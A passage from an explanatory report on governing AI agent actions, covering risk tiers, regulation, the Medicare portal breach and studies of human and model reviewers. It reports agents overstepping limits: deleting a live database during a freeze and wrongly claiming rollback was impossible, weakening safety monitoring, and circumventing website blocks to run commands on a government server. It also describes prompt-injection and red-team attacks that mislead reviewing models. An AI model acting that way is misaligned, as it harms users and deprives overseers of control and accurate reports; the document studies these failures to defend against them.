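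The organisation has to decide for itself which actions need approval, because agents are poor judges of this. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The PocketOS agent made the opposite mistake when it guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system.

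Another test is how many people or how much money the action affects. The same email tool can send a message to one colleague or to every patient of a hospital, so the organisation has to decide which calls need approval by their arguments as well as by tool.

It also matters whether an action has effects outside the organisation. If an agent files a document in the wrong internal folder, staff can move it and ask colleagues to ignore it. If the agent sends the document to a supplier, the organisation has to rely on the supplier's goodwill to disregard it. Requests to outside websites also count as external actions, even when the agent is only reading a page, because each request sends data to someone else's computer.

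The last test is whether the action changes permissions or monitoring. Such a change can look harmless on the other tests. An administrator can turn a log back on with one click, but nobody can recover the entries missed while it was off, and a wider permission affects every later action. The two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring would have had less to interpret if software had enforced a flat prohibition.

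One bad answer is usually enough to move an action into a stricter group. Averaging the answers would let an irreversible action through because it was small and internal. UT Austin's slides use a similar scheme with five tiers:

- Reading code and inspecting logs are automatic.
- Edits to a private working copy are automatic too, with a record of the changes.
- A draft that colleagues can see triggers a notification.
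- Emails, grades and software releases need a person to approve the exact action.
- Deleting data or replacing a master key needs two people or an emergency procedure.

The slides add that whether an action needs approval should depend on its impact, not on how hard it is to program. For example, one line of code may be enough to publish wrong grades for a whole class.

Actions that nobody classified in advance need a default, and the safe default is to refuse them or ask for approval. UT Austin's slides warn against treating an approver's absence as permission, which is tempting when an agent is working overnight and its job is stuck.

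An action's group can also change during a task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session, although the same message would have been acceptable earlier. Tallam also argues that the controlling software needs more options than approving or refusing a request. It might narrow the request, change its arguments or defer it until some condition holds. For example, if an agent asks for every record on a ward, the software could provide only the one it needs, without human review.

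### A hospital agent

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an agent that can read patient records and use the hospital's ordering and messaging systems. The hospital might sort five of its actions like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | How many people does it touch? | Does it leave the hospital? | Does it change permissions or monitoring? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a record | Yes, by discarding the summary | One patient | No | No | Runs freely |
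| Draft a medication order | Yes, by deleting the draft | One patient | No | No | Runs within limits |
| Submit the order | Only until the patient takes the drug | One patient, with possibly serious harm | No | No | Waits for the prescriber |
| Message a patient | No | One patient, or thousands in a bulk message | Yes | No | Waits for approval, apart from fixed reminders |
| Change access rights | Partly: staff can restore the rights, but not the privacy of records already read | Potentially every patient | Possibly | Yes | Forbidden |

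The agent can summarize a patient's record without approval, but only after the harness has opened that single record for a doctor treating the patient. If the model runs on another company's computers, the record leaves the hospital whenever the agent reads it, so the hospital's contract has to cover this before anyone uses the agent. A summary can also do harm by leaving out an allergy. Requiring approval for each summary would help little, because the approver would have to read the whole record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Linking each statement to the original entry and occasionally checking a few summaries against the full records would probably help more.

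The hospital can limit the agent's drafts to drugs on its approved list and to doses within a range for the patient's weight. Drafts also have to stay where no nurse or pharmacist can act on them. If the pharmacy's software starts preparing doses from drafts, the hospital should treat drafts as orders, because they now have the same effect.

Once an order is submitted, the agent's work can physically affect the patient. The prescriber can cancel it only until a nurse gives the dose, which may be minutes later for an urgent drug. Reviewers miss some dangerous actions, so the hospital would also want ordinary software to check the order against the patient's recorded allergies before the prescriber sees it.

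Whether a message needs approval depends on its content. The agent can send a reminder within set limits if the wording is fixed and the time comes straight from the booking system. A message about a test result needs a clinician's approval, because the patient may act on it before anyone notices an error. The agent may not change access rights, even with approval, because an agent that could widen its own access, or persuade a tired administrator to approve the change, could get round the restrictions in the other four rows of the table.

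### Payments and infrastructure

A payments team has an advantage over a hospital because it can measure most mistakes in money. A company might let its agent pay suppliers on an existing list up to 1,000 dollars an invoice and 5,000 dollars a day. Larger payments would need approval from someone in finance, and those above 20,000 dollars would need approval from two people. Payments to a new payee would need approval at any amount, since a thief could use a small first payment to test whether the agent will pay. The company should treat a change to a listed supplier's bank details as a new payee, because the new account might not belong to the supplier.

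Two-person approval works only if both people check the request, rather than the second signing because the first did. The company should also stop the person who adds a payee from approving the first payment to it, because otherwise one dishonest or deceived employee could complete both steps.

In infrastructure, meaning the servers and databases that keep a service running, it is often hard to predict how far the effects of a change will spread. Teams therefore usually separate diagnosis from repair. The agent gets a read-only key so it can examine logs and measurements freely. The team should first make sure these contain no passwords or customer data. If the agent finds a fault, it proposes a change and tries it on a test copy. After a person approves the change, the system applies it to a few live servers and checks for errors before continuing to the rest, so that a bad change affects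 few users and staff can reverse it early.

Staging fails if the key for the test copy also gives access to the live system. PocketOS had this weakness and, according to the UT Austin slides, so did the system in the Replit case. Some changes also can't be made gradually. An engineer can try a new program on 1% of servers, but deleting a shared table of customers deletes it for everybody, so that action should require two people.

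### The cost of asking

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes about 16.7 hours, more than two eight-hour workdays. Reviewing 2% of them, or 40 actions, takes 20 minutes.

The real saving is smaller, because those 40 actions are the difficult ones and 30 seconds may be too short for them. At five minutes each, they take 3 hours and 20 minutes, a fifth of the time needed to review all 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each. Some organisations can't limit review to 2% of actions. If 200 of the hospital agent's 2,000 actions are medication orders, prescribers have to review at least 10%, which takes 1 hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Not all of that is extra work, because prescribers already sign orders.

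Reviewing 2% of actions before they run can stop only the harmful actions included in that 2%. If 10 of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful, a random 2% will include one of them every five days on average. Selecting actions by risk should catch far more, but any harmful action misjudged as low-risk will run without approval.

Random checks are more useful after actions have run, for finding mistakes in the sorting. Suppose 1% of the actions that run without approval should have been in a stricter group. A random sample of 20 a day would include at least one of them on about 18% of days, and over ten days the chance of finding one rises to about 87%. At 30 seconds each, the checks take ten minutes a day. They can't stop the misplaced action, but they let the organisation correct the policy before the same thing happens many more times.

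Replacing approval of an action with a fixed limit saves nearly all the time a reviewer would spend on it. Tallam's prototype policy engine reached each decision in under ten microseconds, although Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a live agent. A team that keeps approving the same harmless request could probably write a rule to handle it. Continuing to review it by hand risks the approval fatigue that Anthropic reported among Claude Code users.

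### What the rules require

The way an organisation sorts actions may also have to satisfy the law, and legal requirements for people differ considerably. The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. One group, in Annex III, covers uses such as hiring, credit assessment and emergency patient triage. Another, under Annex I, covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only summarises records may be in neither group, while one that recommends drug doses could well count as part of a medical device.

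Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires designers and operators to account for people's tendency to rely on the system too much.

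Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it generally doesn't require them to approve each action. A hospital could comply with an agent that submits orders by itself while a trained clinician watches and can stop it, if that oversight is adequate to the risk. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

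None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all four of these articles. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, reports a 12-month delay for products under Annex I, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review cautions against treating the amendment as a general pause, since it postponed only part of the Act.

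In the United States, Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a human decision for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs such as opioids. An assistant may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign, using two separate proofs of identity such as a password and a physical token. The prescriber may not share them. An AI agent could therefore prepare the prescription, but a prescriber who gave it the password and token would break the rule. The rule covers drugs that patients take home, not doses that a hospital orders for immediate use on the ward.

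Financial markets move too fast for anyone to approve each trade, and the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading doesn't require it. Firms must set automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders before those orders reach the market. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The regulation does require a human decision after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, when the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Agents that repeat small actions in other fields could use the same arrangement, so that a person approves each batch instead of each action.

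The documents that deal most directly with agents are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict what an agent can reach and to require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is close to the sorting described above. Ignoring the advice is not itself illegal, though Singapore's laws still apply to what a company's agent does.

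The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In it, the centre asks how organisations should identify agents, decide what they may do and trace their actions to a responsible person. The paper sets no requirements but proposes a project to demonstrate answers using existing standards.

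### The Medicare portal breach

All these rules depend on somebody knowing what the agent is doing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company didn't tell the government for nearly twelve weeks. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on spending in the national health system. Services Australia, a government agency, runs it.

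The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in *Press conference* (2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's research team gave an internal model a task that involved researching public spending on medicines online. When websites repeatedly blocked its requests, the model looked for ways around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The article dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

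The agent had internet access and no more authority over the portal than any member of the public. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its public products. In an email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had worked out how to send commands through the portal's public pages and have the server run them. The model needed no private account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted anything, and Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual.

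The delays came on both sides, though mostly on OpenAI's:

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
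| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and reports to the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

Sorting actions by name would not have caught this case. "Research public spending" sounds harmless, and most of the agent's requests were probably ordinary attempts to read web pages, but the same internet connection let it send instructions to a government server. People could not realistically have approved each request either. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and one person spending 30 seconds on each of just one billion runs would need about 950 years. A more practical control would have been to stop the agent automatically after repeated refusals, since a website's refusal is fairly good evidence that the agent has reached the limit of its authority. That control would still depend on software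 recognising refusals, and some blocks are only faults or traffic limits.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who thought the main lesson was how long both sides took to detect the incident. He argued that if OpenAI couldn't see what its agent was doing in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. As a security vendor, his company has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support him, since OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing old runs.

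In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It wants developers and governments to work out together how to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), the company promised an Australian task force and credits from a 1-billion-dollar fund to support government work. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

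The government wants duties that it can enforce. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misbehaviour by models as well as cyber incidents, within a fixed time. It also criticises the government's procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident, and says agencies were slow to consider what this one meant beyond the technical fault. The review says agencies should also put fewer systems on the open internet where possible and replace old technology.

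In November, ministers said they had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government is also considering making it a criminal offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. It plans to introduce the AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting duty could shorten the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email after documenting the breach, but not the eight weeks before that, when the company had not yet found the breach.

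## How well people and reviewing models catch dangerous actions

An approval point is useful only if the reviewer refuses dangerous requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often people and a reviewing model do so, when it explained why Claude Code would no longer ask most users for approval by default. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a reviewing model checks the agent's actions instead.

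### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

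The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| Number of commands | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
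| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the model would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the testers stopped alone, but only six more than the model stopped alone. The testers did especially badly on the commands the model missed, refusing 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a model beside them. They might do better with fewer prompts to read, or worse because they expected the model to catch everything.

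Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner, which could explain part of the drop.

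Anthropic was measuring its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain. The more serious doubt is whether the human figure applies to people who would themselves be harmed if they approved a dangerous action.

### Why the human rate varies

The testers weren't protecting their own systems, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It collected 13 studies that looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Nine found it. The four that didn't all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the three studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A developer guarding a live database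 would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though Anthropic's study can't show how many more.

People also catch more when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions. Some approvals may have reflected preference rather than inattention, since buying a lounge pass is partly a matter of taste.

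The information in the prompt can also affect how well people catch unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the user allowed only summary totals and that the agent built the file from raw invoices.

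Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. They approved 32.5% when the prompt also showed the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when it also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The difference between those last two results could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Participants took a median of 33 seconds to answer the fullest prompt, twice as long as the conventional one, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with it.

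The 13.6% figure therefore applies to a rare danger in a short prompt, when the reviewer has nothing at stake. The first two conditions are common in real coding work, but reviewers there usually do have something at stake.

### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review commands, because most of the commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of the prompts.

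Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of those plans. Users see a plan at a natural pause and can compare it with what they wanted, whereas reviewing a command interrupts the work and requires them to predict the command's effects. This is a good reason to ask users about the goal and scope before an agent starts, and to ask less often about individual commands.

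The 39% doesn't mean that people are good at finding dangers in plans, though, because they may reject a plan for being too complicated or using the wrong design. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so something still has to check its actions. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

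Many users have found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules had the same effect, such as allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A realistic alternative to a reviewing model may therefore be no review.

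Anthropic also examined flagged sessions from May and June, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

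These percentages are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions also aren't a random sample. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall without any reduction in accidents.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The shares ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving actions this way was almost as common among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). People can go back to finished code, but they have to judge a command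 before they can see its effects.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. The survey can't establish the cause. It also relies on self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is often sensible, so the 64% figure doesn't measure how often people made mistakes.

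About 65% of respondents wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. When they intervened on their own initiative, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem readier to correct what an agent is trying to do than the commands it runs, which fits the figures on plans.

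### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Researchers had observed approval fatigue in people's responses to computer warnings long before AI agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study that found people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

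Automation bias can affect even a fully alert person on the first approval prompt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors it produces: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. The second error is a danger whenever a person reviews actions after a model has, since they may take the lack of a warning as evidence that an action is safe.

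The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

People may also be unaware that they have stopped checking properly, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that the review was careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made a visible check fail, but they often missed errors that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident in the result.

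Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows as agents improve. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues propose designing work around the reviewer's attention, for example by rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

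Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who works perfectly for 25 reviews and then deteriorates. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the filter missed some. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When 50 harmless actions came first, the malicious one succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

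Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so these results show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% supports the assumed direction. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, and fewer prompts alone would not have fixed that.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's current documentation makes auto mode the usual starting point for interactive sessions on every plan, and describes roughly this order of checks:

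1. Claude Code applies rules that the user or organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt for a person, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let any program run.
2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly run without further review.
3. The reviewing model checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
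4. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the version Anthropic's engineers described at launch, the model reviewed actions in two stages. A quick pass gave a one-word answer and leaned towards blocking. Only the actions it flagged went to a slower pass, where the model reasoned about each one. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower pass cut this to 0.4% but let a few more dangerous actions through.

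The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because these may contain injected instructions. The reviewer therefore sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

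Anthropic's configuration guide lists data exfiltration, meaning sending private data to an outside destination, as the built-in "hard deny", which no instruction can override in auto mode. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can override most other blocks with a specific instruction. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

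The default rules also block the agent from deleting stored data that it did not create and the user did not name. As written, that rule covers the PocketOS deletion, although the agent there ran in another company's product.

A user can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewing model then blocks matching actions. The model rereads the limit from the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit may be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

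### What auto mode misses

Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise. Anthropic's engineers also tested 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The complete system missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission for a force-push. The engineers wrote that the model finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether it covers the action's full consequences. They had not found a change to the model's instructions that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

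When dangerous actions are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured, auto mode would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless actions. A user who looks through the blocked actions would mostly find mistakes, and could get into the habit of overruling the blocks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the model again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks.

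The results on the unseen attacks are the better evidence of general improvement, because Anthropic could not have tuned the model to them. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed all the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not directly measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the reviewing model did not check file edits, which can be as destructive as commands. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can inspect them later through version control, but this helps only if someone looks before the damage spreads.

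Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewing model to stop.

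### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex requests an action beyond those limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it. *OpenAI's Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes this as a change of reviewer that gives Codex no new permissions.

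*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how automatic review reduces interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

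OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it saw, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. OpenAI presents its high rate as a sign that the reviewer rarely interrupts work, while Anthropic presents its users' rate as a sign that they approve requests carelessly. Both may be right, but a test has to include requests that the person or model should refuse, because an approval rate alone doesn't show whether the approvals were correct.

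OpenAI ran similar tests, in which the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases where an agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections intended to run malicious code or send data out. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, an assessment that often matched researchers' own judgement. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic paid for those tests, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

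OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and can look up missing information. This gives it more context than Anthropic's reviewer, but also exposes it more to injected text and persuasive explanations. Anthropic found that adding agent messages and tool results made its own reviewer worse at catching agents that went too far.

Codex stops the current turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action. The reviewer takes that approval into account, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

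Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. They also say it does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

### Whether a model may give approval

The evidence strongly favours using reviewing models for routine approval prompts. Anthropic's model caught more than six times as many planted commands as the testers did, and fatigue didn't affect it. Many users switch checks off when the prompts become annoying, so a less intrusive check will often be used where there would otherwise be none. Anthropic reports that organisations produce about 25% more code changes per user with auto mode, though early adopters may differ in other ways.

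Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts much of this and agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it still allowed, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the program it runs steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this.

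One reason to have a human decide is that a reviewing model's judgement is probabilistic. The model may refuse an action in one wording and allow it in another, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Because many customers use the same reviewer, one successful trick could work against all of them. A fixed limit can rule out an action entirely, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says its reviewing model can do.

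People's judgement is also probabilistic, and in Anthropic's test it was much worse. The objection to probabilistic review supports setting fixed limits or making a dangerous action impossible, but it gives no particular reason to prefer a person. It would favour people if they reliably caught what models missed, but in Anthropic's test they caught six of 116.

Responsibility is a better argument for keeping a human approver. A model can't lose its job, pay compensation or explain itself to a patient's family. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording every approval against a named person, so that an organisation can trace careless ones. The paper acknowledges that its system can't control how well that person evaluates the request. If someone has already answered fifty prompts that afternoon, recording their name on the next one identifies who to blame but probably does little to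 prevent an accident. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents already worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

A person can be responsible for an agent's actions without approving every command. A manager who lets a model approve routine changes to a test system can answer for that choice, just as a shop owner can answer for setting a refund limit. The manager must know what the model may approve and be able to withdraw the permission.

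For a few actions, the person's decision matters in itself. Whether to delete a customer's records or take a service offline may depend on unwritten promises and priorities. In some fields, the law also requires a person to decide. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its engineers wrote earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment is consistent with their view, because it measured what typical testers did under ordinary conditions, not what a careful expert can do.

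A common compromise is to let a model handle routine cases and send the rest to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should reach a human reviewer.

This reduces the number of prompts, but people can still approve the wrong ones. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven. Participants who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so the shorter list didn't make people noticeably more careful. The prompts described each action plainly but didn't say that a model had found it suspicious or that it went beyond the task. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that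 showing reviewers the original restriction and the relevant history would help more than shortening the list alone.

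## Making sure an approval governs what is executed

Suppose a clerk approves the refund for the cracked kettle and rejects another for a toaster. The shop must then pay the first refund and not the second. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, call these duties bounded authorisation completeness and refusal safety. Bounded authorisation completeness means that the system must finish every approved action within a set number of steps, as long as the action is still possible, the approval still stands and its conditions still hold. Refusal safety means that a refused effect must not happen after the decision, even if the system later reverses the effect.

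A system can easily pass a test that checks only whether it completes approved actions or only whether it prevents refused ones. Deng and colleagues ran two trivial strategies on 100 approvals and 100 refusals. Doing nothing prevented all the refused actions but completed none of the approved ones, while doing everything completed all 200 actions, including the 100 that had been refused.

### From the request to the record

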